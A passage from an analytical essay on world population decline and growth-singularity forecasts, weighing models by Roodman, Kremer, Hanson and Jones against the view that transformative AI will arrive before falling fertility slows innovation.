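There is little reason to think that he and his co-authors expected an infinite population. MacEachern finds it hard to tell from von Foerster's papers how far the article was a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick, but he doubts that the authors believed in the date. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) reports that von Foerster described the paper to Rocha, a complexity scientist, as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to do something about population growth. Rocha was responding to a 2026 *Science*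 article by Javier Birchenall. By Rocha's summary, Birchenall credits the equation with a modelling innovation and some successful predictions before it eventually failed, but misses the joke. Rocha thinks the larger point was that past trends can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

That is also the main lesson for forecasts of a technological singularity. A curve with only three constants fitted almost two thousand years of data, yet within about twenty years of publication the growth rate had fallen permanently below the rate it predicted. Nothing in the fit indicated that this would happen, because the link between resources and births had never failed on that scale before.

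Yakovenko tries to correct the hyperbolic curve so that population peaks instead of becoming infinite. Using data up to 2023, he finds that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, with a growth singularity in 2030. His adjusted formula instead predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The data so far can't support the predicted fall. The formula is nearly symmetrical around 2030, so it makes the population fall about as fast as it rose, whatever happens to births and deaths. The UN, which does model births and deaths, expects growth to continue until the 2080s.

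### Roodman's random growth model

Economic output did not slow down as much as population did, so a growth singularity in output might still be possible. Roodman studied this question for Open Philanthropy, using world product because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

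Roodman's model can be written roughly as

growth rate = s × Y^B + random shocks,

where Y is output and s and B are constants that he estimates from the data. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, as in Kremer's model. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. Without shocks, any value above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date.

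The shocks stand for events such as plagues, wars and important inventions. Their effects last because a change in output today also changes later growth rates. In one of Roodman's twenty simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it has not exploded by AD 5000. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner and other breakthroughs followed.

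Roodman then ran the model 10,000 times from each end of the series, varying the constants to allow for errors in the fit. Starting from 10,000 BC, the median date of the explosion was 1527. Starting from 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. This can't be a sensible estimate for the real world, because it leaves out the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible instead of nearly certain, but he reports that it didn't.

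He also tested the model against history by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its forecast with what followed. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low relative to the forecasts. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. The Industrial Revolution was therefore probably more of a break than a smooth curve allows, and recent growth has been slower than the curve implies.

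The recent shortfall in growth implies a later date for the growth singularity. Without random shocks, the time left before the singularity is 1/(B × growth rate). If 28 years remained in 2019 and B is 0.55, the economy should have been growing by more than 6% a year. But it had taken 19 years to double, an average of about 3.7% a year. At that rate the formula gives 50 years, which would put the singularity around 2069 instead of 2047.

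Roodman has a theoretical reason to take the explosion seriously. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, output comes from labour, capital, skills and technology. People can invest output in capital and skills, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so growth settles to a steady pace. Roodman instead lets people invest output in all four.

Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs raises output nine-fold, to 36. Growth keeps accelerating because technology raises the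 productivity of everything else.

This example is weak on labour because it assumes that a richer society produces more workers, as in Malthus's time. Since the demographic transition, richer societies have tended to have fewer children. Roodman notes that an input growing at a fixed rate can prevent the explosion if it is important enough to the economy. The number of human workers could be such an input.

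Roodman is cautious about the date. He notes that technology may have a limit, and that aviation has advanced much less impressively since the first moon landing and the Boeing 747 than in the half-century before. New inventions also take time to spread, which rules out literally infinite growth but still allows enormous growth. When he adds exhaustible natural resources to his model, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable in the long run and might spike or plunge. If the old pattern does continue, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of the next explosion.

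### Garfinkel's objection

Both the fitted curves and the theory depend on the claim that growth was already accelerating before the Industrial Revolution. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) finds very little evidence for this. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but this could have been a single jump from one kind of economy to another, in which case there is no long trend to extrapolate.

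His main objection concerns the data. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The archaeological datasets he considers best grounded are weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates the role of innovation in early farming societies, and that it may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main constants is estimated from newer data.

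Estimates of how fast the world's population doubled before 1500 depend heavily on a few guesses. Common estimates put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows how the doubling times change if the AD 1 figure is too low by a factor of 1.5.

| Period | Doubling time if 170 million in AD 1 | Doubling time if 255 million in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|
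| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 1,850 years | 1,670 years |
| AD 1 to 1500 | 1,130 years | 2,040 years |

Growth sped up after AD 1 if the usual figure is right, but slowed down if the larger one is. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defends continuous acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, accepts that an error this large is plausible and that the real one could be larger.

Other studies that find the hyperbolic pattern add little independent support. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy, but it relies on De Long's output series, whose early values come from population estimates, so it rests on the same guesses about early population.

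Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim. Garfinkel asked whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which would make B equal to 1. Any B above 0 leads to a growth singularity, and Roodman's own estimate is only 0.55. This is a good point, but the early data are still inconclusive. When Garfinkel fitted a similar equation to population before 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. That counts against Kremer's value of 1, but it is consistent with both exponential growth (a value of 0) and a substantial acceleration.

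Roodman also asked for an explicit statistical model of the alternative. Any curve can appear to fit if nobody says how large the errors may be or how they should behave, so a comparison by eye proves little. He conceded, though, that growth may well have come in separate bursts, which is consistent with his own model's trouble with the nineteenth century. He also conceded that with such poor data, elaborate statistics might not be much more informative than an informal debate.

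Christiano made a stronger argument for continuous acceleration. Discarding the doubtful figures removes one piece of evidence for it, but growth also kept accelerating after 1500, when the data are better. A model with three separate exponentials fits that period badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve and so should fit better. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two kinds of economy could last a few centuries, and that nobody knows what shape growth should take during that time.

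Yakovenko's fit could support either side. Population growth from 1700 to 2000 closely follows a hyperbola, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. But extending the curve further back requires a break around 1693, when the speed of population growth roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although coal supplied little of the world's energy that early.

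The evidence is good for acceleration since about 1500 but poor for a steady hyperbolic trend over ten thousand years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is slightly more favourable to the trend, calling the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit. The doubt affects predicted dates like 2047, which depend on the smooth curve, more than the possibility of another acceleration. If growth came in jumps, there could be another, as Hanson expects, but we can't predict when from the older data.

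### How AI could restart the loop

The 2019 Slate Star Codex essay *1960* combines the population story with a prediction about AI. Its author, Scott Alexander, credits most of the good ideas in it to Christiano and calls it very speculative. He observes that the world economy's doubling time fell for thousands of years, on a trend that implied infinite growth in the early twenty-first century. The doubling time stopped falling around 1960, and Alexander thinks this happened because population left its own hyperbolic path at about the same time.

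In the old loop, a richer world could feed more people, some of whom made discoveries. The Industrial Revolution partly replaced people with machines, so each person could do far more work, but as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things." After the demographic transition, extra wealth no longer produced extra people. A rich society could send a larger share of its population to college, but only up to a limit. Alexander concludes that the demographic transition cancelled the singularity.

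AI could restore the missing connection. If machines can do research, a richer world can build more of them, and their discoveries make it richer still. This would work even if the machines were not much more intelligent than humans, because more money would buy more research without a twenty-five-year wait for each new generation of researchers.

When a reader suggested that AI would first make human researchers more productive, Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth. If one AI assistant doubles a scientist's output, a second will not necessarily triple it. The number of scientists would still limit progress, though at a higher level. For the loop to restart, AI has to replace the scarce human contribution, or reduce the need for it so much that it no longer limits progress.

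The explanation for the slowdown is less convincing than the account of how AI might reverse it. In Kremer's model, technology's growth rate depends on the size of the population, which has almost tripled since 1960, from 3 billion to 8.3 billion. Technology should therefore have advanced almost three times as fast, even though population growth had slowed. Instead, growth has been slower and steadier than the old trend implied.

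One possible reason, which Alexander mentions, is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, the number of researchers has to keep rising just to maintain the pace of progress. This would explain why even 8 billion people have not brought faster growth. It would also make the future decline in population more serious, which is the starting point for those who expect innovation to stall.

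The acceleration could restart even if ideas get harder to find. Roodman finds that his model can still explode in that case if research resources grow fast enough, and a population of machines could grow much faster than the human population ever did. But a restart also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the long-run population record gives little information about that.

The argument does not give a date for when AI will be able to do research on its own. Von Foerster's equation put a growth singularity in 2026, but that date doesn't apply to AI because it came from a loop that ran through human births. Roodman's date of 2047 extends a trend from the era of that loop, so it doesn't predict when engineers will build a replacement for the loop.

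A restart could also be gradual. Suppose AI restores the loop in 2035, with the economy growing at 3.7% a year and B at Roodman's value of 0.55. The growth rate would take about 25 years to double to 7.4%, and the growth singularity would come around 2085, close to when the UN expects population to peak. With B at 1, it would come around 2062. Both calculations assume that the new loop is only as strong as the old one. If companies could double the number of AI researchers every year, growth would accelerate much faster until something else limited it, such as energy, physical experiments or the time people take to adopt new inventions.

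## The view that AI will arrive first

In 2019 Alexander wrote that the demographic transition had cancelled the singularity. Three years later, in "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries", he argued that population decline would hardly matter because he expected a singularity to come first. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released the piece as an episode on 5 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT launched.

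### Alexander's argument

The essay's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Falling birth rates and genetic change will do only limited harm before 2100.
2. A singularity will very probably happen before 2100, through AI or, failing that, through genetic engineering for intelligence.
3. It is not worth speculating about what happens after a singularity.
4. So problems that demographers forecast for 2100 or later are not worth acting on now.

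Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the harm is limited, citing projections for single countries. Immigration would raise the population of the United States from 330 million to 430 million by 2100, and Germany's would shrink only from 80 million to 70 million. Japan would fall from 125 million to 70 million and China from 1.4 billion to 800 million, but both would still have more people than in the early 1900s, when Westerners feared that East Asians would overrun them. Alexander assumed that world population would grow until about 2100. Other projections have growth ending in the 2080s or, in a *Lancet* study cited in *Thoughts on world population day 2026 and what might come next* (2026), in 2064.

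Comparing total populations this way ignores age. Seventy million Japanese in 2100 would include far more old people than the 50 million of a century ago. Alexander accepts that aging will hurt, but expects it to look more like later retirement than an apocalypse. He considers genetic change a small effect too, a loss of about 2.5 IQ points by 2100 if Icelandic data apply elsewhere.

Alexander also agrees that fewer people will have fewer ideas, but thinks the growing difficulty of making discoveries matters much more. By his rough reading of the research, the number of researchers must grow tenfold per century just to keep science moving at the same speed. Without that growth, progress in 2100 would run at 10% of today's rate, and losing 30% of the population would lower it to 7%. He finds it hard to worry about such a small difference, but it is still a loss of 30% of whatever progress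 remains. A tenfold slowdown per century would halve the pace of research about every 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in a singularity unless AI escapes the trend. He allows that young fields may be an exception.

Alexander puts the chance of getting neither kind of singularity at 5 to 10%. He gives about even odds that the world will still be recognizable in 2050. In a weaker version of his argument, technology falls short of a singularity but still changes enough that underpopulation is no longer worth discussing.

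An appendix covers the case in which none of this happens. The Amish, a religious community in the United States, have about seven children per family, and their numbers double every twenty years. If that continued, there would be 450 million Amish in 2250, slightly more than the 430 million Americans outside high-fertility religious groups. A long population decline could therefore reverse, but it would take centuries, and the Amish would have to maintain their birth rate and keep their children in the community.

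### Sumner's event horizon

The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, reached a similar view in early 2025, though he was much less confident about AI. He considers three possible futures. In the first, AI progress slows dramatically. In the second, superintelligence proves impossible for now, but billions of robots with human-level intelligence take over almost all jobs. In the third, superintelligence arrives and moves the world in a direction he can't imagine.

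Even human-level robots would make population forecasts useless. Sumner imagines everyone living like a billionaire, except for goods that stay scarce, such as oceanfront homes. People might have even fewer children because they had so many entertaining things to do. Or robots might make child-rearing so cheap and pleasant that large families became the centre of life for people without jobs. Sumner has no idea which would happen. Public finances would be equally hard to forecast, since a debt that looks unsustainable today could become trivial if AI led to extremely fast growth.

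This makes the AI-first view easier to defend, because it requires only transformative AI, not machines more intelligent than humans. It still requires capable robots, and one of Sumner's readers objected that robots are a separate problem on which progress has been slow. Sumner leans towards slower progress than the optimists expect, with AI transforming the economy "one robot at a time". Forecasts would then get gradually worse the further ahead they were made, with no sharp horizon, and a projection for 2045 might still be useful when one for 2080 was not.

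Sumner cautions that governments should not run their finances on the expectation of winning the lottery, even though many AI experts put the odds of winning close to 100%. A good reason for this is that a government that borrows against explosive growth that never comes must repay the debt with a shrinking workforce, while one that saves and then gets the growth has only given up a little spending just before becoming rich.

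### Later versions

The view has become more common as expectations for AI have risen. In 2026 bistrofan, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked why people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most things humans can) also worry about birth rates. Bistrofan argued that birth rates won't matter if AI destroys humanity, and that if AI goes well, artificial wombs may bear children and robots may raise them. Bistrofan also pointed out that even if AGI takes 40 years instead of four, it will arrive in 2066, almost two decades before the world's population is due to peak.

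The same discussion includes an estimate that more than 2 billion people would remain after 200 years if every country had South Korea's birth rate. This is badly mistaken, and bistrofan later partly corrected it. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes a calculation by Fernández-Villaverde that only about 3.5% of a population remains after a century at 0.75 children per woman, which is close to South Korea's recent rate. That would leave about 300 million people worldwide after 100 years and 10 million after 200, or somewhat more with population momentum included. The AI-first view therefore depends on AI coming early, because very low fertility would shrink the population severely if it lasted long enough.

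RealClearMarkets' *The China and U.S. Birthrate* (2025) argues more modestly that there is "very little" to the supposed crisis in China because technology lets companies do more with fewer people. Its example is the Chinese online bank MYBank, where applying for a loan takes about three minutes and approval takes one second.

The entrepreneur Elon Musk applies the same reasoning to private savings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports that he said in January 2026 that nobody should worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots will have made goods abundant. By July, according to Fortune (2026), he was predicting that money would be irrelevant by 2036. Yet Musk also calls birth rates a top priority for every country, which puzzled bistrofan. The two positions are compatible if he regards children as insurance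 against being wrong about AI, but that reasoning would also justify saving for retirement. The economist Allison Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, rejects his advice, although she calls herself an AI optimist and owns shares that would gain from AI.

According to Stenlund (2026), in *Meta-chef*, Alex Schultz, a senior executive at Meta, says that ageing and falling birth rates make it urgent to raise productivity through AI. Alexander instead sees AI as a reason to stop thinking about population decline.

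### Too few workers or too few jobs

Alexander objects that to worry about having too few workers for each pensioner is to fear a labour shortage, while many people also fear that machines will cause mass unemployment. "You really have to choose one or the other," he writes, and he chooses to worry about unemployment. He adds that workers can expect better pay when they are scarce, and that shortages encourage people to invent labour-saving machines.

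The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *It’s Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, makes the same complaint about American newspapers, which print warnings about a shrinking workforce alongside warnings that AI will take all the jobs. He is sceptical that AI will do so, since he sees almost no effect on employment so far, but he mainly objects that nobody seems to notice that the two warnings conflict.

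The two fears contradict each other only if they concern the same work at the same time. AI could replace accountants in 2035 while nursing homes still can't find carers. Sumner expects AI to replace office workers before plumbers. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, thinks humans will still be needed for complex physical work and for jobs that depend on charisma and persuasion. He expects their pay to rise relative to other incomes as AI systems outnumber them. Former accountants could become carers, but *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* notes that nobody knows whether displaced workers will retrain as successfully as they did in the past.

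Pensions funded by taxes on wages could also suffer from a shortage of workers and from automation in turn, since both reduce the revenue. A highly automated economy could easily produce enough for its old people, but whether they received it would depend on governments passing laws to tax profits or machines instead of wages.

Alexander's claim that scarce labour encourages automation has some support. According to MIT, the economists Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott studied whether 70 years of falling birth rates had slowed growth. In countries with lower birth rates, output per working-age adult grew faster and inventors filed more patents for labour-saving technology. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* reports that a birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 16% more growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and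 capital used) over 30 years.

Smith doubts that this is cause and effect. The result for countries weakens and loses statistical significance with controls for differences such as education and urbanization. Output per working-age adult also leaves out retirees, who matter most here, so it can rise while output per person stagnates if more of the population has retired. And the data come mostly from a time when women had more than two children on average. Smith also notes that Acemoglu has argued elsewhere that AI on its current path will push down wages without raising productivity much. If so, it could hardly make up for a shortage of workers. Alexander's demand for consistency therefore also applies to people who are relaxed about ageing, because their view depends on automation raising productivity.

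### Harms that come before 2050

Ageing begins before the population peaks. One of Sumner's readers gives figures for Japan, which had about 30 people of retirement age for every 100 of working age in 2004. It now has about 50, and by around 2060 it will have about 70. If each pension is worth half the average wage and people of working age pay for all of them, the necessary contribution rises from 15% of wages in 2004 to 25% now and 35% around 2060.

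Between now and 2060, that would lower the share of wages that workers keep from 75% to 65%. Wages would have to rise by about 15% to make up for it, or 0.4% a year over 35 years. Wages in many economies have grown much faster than that without AI. The reader concludes that the coming increase need not be worse than the last one, which Japan survived. The example leaves out medical and nursing care, and a country with South Korea's birth rate will age much further. Still, it supports Alexander's view that ageing is a serious but manageable burden in most countries.

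More births could not lighten this burden in time. A child born in 2026 will need support until about 2050, so a baby boom would first add to the number of dependants. Later retirement, immigration and ordinary automation would all help sooner. Alexander's dates are a fairly strong argument against paying for births to get more workers, because the benefit would begin around the year he gives even odds for the Singularity, but a poor argument against reforming pensions, which would help in the 2030s and 2040s whatever happens later.

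### Unpredictable or unimportant

If nobody can foresee the world after the Singularity, nobody can know that population size will be irrelevant in it. Machines might make human labor worthless, but the number of people alive at the time could still affect how humans share power with machines, or how many people live to enjoy the wealth machines produce.

Complete ignorance supports a narrower conclusion. If a larger population is as likely to help as to harm after the Singularity, the two possibilities cancel out, and a decision made today should depend on the effects before the Singularity and the effects if it never comes. Alexander's argument works well for someone who ignores the effects if it never comes because that outcome is unlikely, but the low probability alone isn't enough to determine whether ignoring them is sensible.

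bistrofan's version makes a bolder claim. To say that robots will raise children and artificial wombs will bear them is to predict what people will do with very powerful AI. It may well be right. But anyone who makes that prediction can't also say that the arrival of such AI makes prediction impossible. Sumner is more consistent here, since he leaves open whether birth rates would rise or fall.

### What a 10% chance can justify

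A small chance of a large loss can make a cheap precaution worthwhile, which is why people insure their houses. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that no transformative AI arrives by 2100, and that population decline would then cost the world $100 trillion in today's money. If a programme starting now cost $2 trillion and would prevent half of that loss, its expected benefit would be $5 trillion, which is more than it cost.

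The programme saves $50 trillion if AI fails to arrive and nothing otherwise, so its expected saving is 10% of $50 trillion, or $5 trillion. After subtracting the cost, it is worth $3 trillion. The result changes with the chance that AI fails to arrive:

| Chance of no transformative AI by 2100 | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 trillion | –$1.5 trillion |
| 4% | $2 trillion | 0 |
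| 5% | $2.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 10% | $5 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 30% | $15 trillion | $13 trillion |

The break-even chance is the programme's cost divided by the loss it would prevent, here $2 trillion divided by $50 trillion, or 4%. Alexander's range of 5 to 10% is just above that, so someone could accept all his forecasts and still pay for the programme. If it cost $10 trillion, the break-even chance would be 20% and he would be right to refuse. His estimate is therefore a good reason to reject expensive measures, but not cheap ones such as research into why birth rates fall.

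The loss is at least as uncertain as the chance. It would be far larger than $100 trillion if a shrinking population endangered the long-term future, as Geruso and Spears suggest in *Depopulation and longtermism*. The example also counts no benefit if AI arrives in, say, 2080, although the programme might have done some good before then.

A world without transformative AI would probably differ from ours in other ways. Governments might have halted AI research because it was too dangerous. One participant in bistrofan's discussion thinks a long pause would make population decline a problem again, perhaps from about 2050, as ageing societies spent their effort on care instead of research and lost skills that people carry in their heads. Another replied that weaker AI systems could still automate enough work to offset the decline. That seems plausible if the pause stopped only the most advanced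 systems.

### Ignoring the problem or postponing it

Alexander's argument could also support waiting to see what AI does, rather than ignoring population decline altogether. Suppose governments delay the $2 trillion programme until 2050 and start it only if transformative AI has not arrived by then. If there is a 50% chance that it hasn't, the expected cost falls to $1 trillion. But starting late is less effective. If the programme then prevents only a third of the loss, the expected saving is 10% of $33 trillion, or $3.3 trillion, which leaves $2.3 trillion after the cost. That is less than the $3 trillion expected from starting now, so waiting is worse.

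Waiting would be better if the late programme could still prevent more than 40% of the loss. Waiting would also be better if the chance of no AI were 5%, because starting now would then be worth $0.5 trillion and waiting about $0.7 trillion. So within Alexander's range, the choice depends on how much harder the problem gets with time.

The 2026 LessWrong essay *Why low fertility rates are a positive feedback loop* argues that low fertility gets considerably harder to reverse over time. As electorates age, more voters own homes and want prices to stay high, which makes it harder for young couples to buy one. Small families become normal, and people copy their friends. Careers also slow down when there are few juniors to supervise. The essay illustrates this with an imaginary company that has four ranks, promotes strictly by seniority, and has the same age distribution as Japan's adult population.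 Workers get their three promotions at 29, 39 and 52 in 1970, and at 39, 53 and 69 in 2023.

Real companies are more flexible. The average age of Japanese company presidents rose only from 54 to 61 between 1990 and 2023, as the essay's author acknowledges with some surprise. The essay doesn't measure how many births each mechanism prevents, and its author accepts that other forces may work in the opposite direction. The mechanisms are plausible, but we can't tell from them how much less effective a programme would be by 2050.

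Arithmetic gives a firmer reason to think that waiting would do harm. If fertility stayed at 1.48 children per woman for one more generation before returning to replacement, the population would eventually settle about 30% lower, and it would stay there unless women then averaged more than 2.1 children. Advanced AI might make it easy to raise fertility that far, but the precaution was meant for the case where advanced AI has not arrived.

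## The view that innovation will stall first

Alexander's argument depends on AI arriving before a shrinking population slows the research behind it. Hanson expects the slowdown to come first. He argues that the world economy will shrink along with the population and that a shrinking economy will produce fewer and fewer innovations. He thinks this leaves room for only limited progress before a pause of several centuries. This is a large change from his earlier estimate, based on the record of growth modes, that the economy would eventually start doubling every few weeks.

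### Why a smaller economy finds fewer innovations

Hanson argues in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* that the rate of innovation follows the size of the economy. Innovations get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, but a richer world that knows more can search more effectively. He concludes that these two effects roughly cancel out, because growth has been roughly exponential apart from rare jumps between modes. If the economy falls to 40% of its peak, people will find at most 40% as many innovations a year as at the peak.

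Even if births later recovered, innovation would not restart until the economy regained its old size. Hanson also expects the decline to reinforce itself. Growing companies pay for large factories and complex systems because these make each product cheaper. With fewer customers, the fixed costs would no longer be worthwhile, and companies would return to simpler methods that cost more per product. The workforce would also be older. Hanson acknowledges some gains, such as more inherited capital and less congestion, but doesn't expect them to revive innovation.

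All this assumes that the economy stays in its present growth mode. That is a big assumption, especially for Hanson, whose earlier work suggested that a new mode could begin this century.

### How much innovation is left

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates how much innovation the world can still expect. He assumes the economy grows exponentially to a peak and then shrinks exponentially forever. In his model, innovation after the peak is proportional to total output after the peak, which is finite even over an infinite future. He then asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce the same total.

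Let output at the peak be 1 a year. If the economy halves every H years, its output t years after the peak is 2^(−t/H), and its total output from then on is

∫₀^∞ 2^(−t/H) dt = H/ln 2.

An economy that instead keeps doubling every D years produces, within T years,

∫₀^T 2^(t/D) dt = (D/ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

If the two totals are equal, ln 2 cancels out and 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D. Therefore

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D).

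When H equals D, T also equals D, so the shrinking economy would produce only as much innovation in its entire future as the growing economy would in one more doubling.

Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and assumes the decline begins in 30 years. He uses population as a stand-in for the economy when choosing H.

| Fertility rate | Halving time H | Innovation after the peak | Total, including 30 years of growth |
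|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28.0 years' worth | 58.0 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43.3 years' worth | 73.3 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 61.9 years' worth | 91.9 years' worth |

A "year's worth" is the innovation a year would produce if the world kept growing as before. Hanson says 73.3 years from the time of writing is about 2097, so the post dates from late 2023. Correcting the halving time for a fertility rate of 1.68 to 93 years lowers the last total to about 85 years' worth.

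The doubling time makes little difference. A doubling time of 20 years, Hanson's figure for growth since 1961, gives a total of 70 years' worth instead of 73. The date of the peak matters much more. If the economy peaked 30 years later, in the mid-2080s, when the UN expects population to peak, his middle estimate would rise by about 40%, to about 104 years' worth. Hanson says such changes can't alter the answer very much, but this one would raise the estimate above his maximum of a century's worth.

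Even the original estimate leaves room for a lot of progress. It allows about three more doublings, roughly as many as the world economy went through between 1961 and 2023 by Hanson's own figures.

A reader of *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* objected that a smaller economy would innovate more slowly without coming to a halt. That seems right for the first century of decline. Suppose the economy peaks in 2053 and halves by 2113. It would then be about as large as it was in 2029, so it would find as many innovations in 2113 as in 2029. They would matter less because the accumulated total would be much larger. A year's innovations would add about 2.9% to that total in 2029, but only 0.6% in 2113. Hanson makes this point in an addition to the post, saying that as the economy shrinks, each period's activity becomes a vanishing fraction of all activity so far.

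### What the limit means for AI

Hanson thinks it will be "quite a challenge to achieve human level AI by this deadline". He has the same doubt about life extension and artificial wombs. For each of these, people must work out the basic idea, solve many practical problems, bring down the cost and satisfy regulators before innovation stalls. Policies that deliberately slow AI would make the deadline harder to meet.

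The deadline amounts to a limit on total research, and it affects AI's arrival date very unevenly. The table uses Hanson's middle case, with a peak after 30 years and a halving time of 60 years.

| Innovation AI still requires | Wait if growth continues | Wait if the economy shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years' worth | 30 years | 30 years |
| 50 years' worth | 50 years | 63 years |
| 60 years' worth | 60 years | 100 years |
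| 70 years' worth | 70 years | 208 years |
| 75 years' worth | 75 years | Not before the economy recovers |

If AI needs 50 years' worth of further innovation, the decline delays it by only 13 years. If it needs 75, the decline prevents it until the economy grows again. Nobody can estimate the amount precisely enough to tell 60 years' worth from 75, so someone who thinks AI needs an amount in that range should be very unsure whether it will arrive before the pause.

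Hanson seems not to have changed his mind since 2023. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, his default forecast is a pause of several centuries, starting in about 40 years, with only an "off chance" that human-level AI arrives first. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview ten years after his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he says he still expects AI to replace humans eventually, as industry replaced farming. But he now fears, and perhaps expects, that the future in the book will take longer to arrive than he had hoped. The book is about computer emulations of individual human brains, so the remark is weaker evidence about other kinds of AI. In October 2026, he was still warning in *Overcoming Bias* that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find better ways to adapt their cultures.

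### Jones's model of a shrinking population

The economist Charles Jones provides a formal basis for this view in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He starts from standard models in which growth comes from new ideas. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. These models usually assume a constant or growing population, and Jones works out what happens if the population shrinks.

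Let A be the stock of knowledge, Ȧ the amount added per year and N the population. Then

Ȧ/A = α × N^λ × A^(−β).

Here α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if additional people partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The population shrinks at a steady rate η, so N = N₀e^(−ηt).

To solve the equation, multiply both sides by A^β. The left side becomes A^(β−1) × Ȧ, which is the rate of change of A^β/β. Adding up the changes from the start to time t gives

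A^β − A₀^β = βαN₀^λ × (1 − e^(−ληt))/(λη).

Now divide by A₀^β. The initial growth rate g₀ equals αN₀^λA₀^(−β), so

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg₀/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt)).

As time passes, the exponential term fades away and knowledge approaches a ceiling:

(A∞/A₀)^β = 1 + βg₀/(λη).

Suppose β is 3, λ is 1, and both g₀ and η are 1% a year. The right side is then 1 + 3 = 4, and the cube root of 4 is about 1.59. Knowledge ends up about 59% above its starting level, and so does income per person if it rises in proportion to knowledge. If the population stayed at its initial size, with the same initial growth in knowledge, knowledge would reach that level after 100 years and keep rising. The shrinking population therefore does as much research over its entire future as the constant population does in 100 years. When λ is 1, that total is H/ln 2 years, as in Hanson's formula.

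Jones takes his values for β and λ from case studies of how research productivity has fallen. The table shows what these values imply for two rates of population decline, starting from 1% growth. The last row shows the case where ideas do not get harder to find.

| Values | Final income, 1% decline a year | Halfway there after | Final income, 0.5% decline a year | Halfway there after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
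| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.59 times today's | 49 years | 1.91 times today's | 86 years |
| β = 2, λ = 0.75 | 1.91 times today's | 73 years | 2.52 times today's | 133 years |
| β = 0, λ = 1 | 2.72 times today's | 97 years | 7.39 times today's | 252 years |

Jones reports final gains of 60 to 90% for a decline of 1% a year and says that knowledge gets halfway there in 85 to 133 years. But his formula gives those times only for a decline of 0.5% a year. At 1%, it gives 49 to 73 years, so the slowdown would arrive sooner than his text suggests.

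In this model, income rises ever more slowly towards a level well above today's while the population dwindles, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". *Low fertility is a degrowth paradise* points out that such gentle stagnation might never bring a crisis that prompts people to act. Jones notes that living standards would instead fall if knowledge decayed at a constant rate. He mentions Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years in a small population. Kremer discussed the same case but thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

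Jones considers two ways a smaller population might keep getting richer. One is that each person would have more machines and buildings. This works only if the population shrinks faster than capital wears out, but he estimates that the population would shrink by perhaps 1% a year or less, while capital wears out at 3 to 5% a year or more. The other is better education. On whether it could make up for a steady loss of people, he says in an article from Stanford GSB, his business school, "Basically, the answer's no." Each generation would have to get more out of its 16 years of schooling than the last, indefinitely, and Jones knows of no data showing such a pattern.

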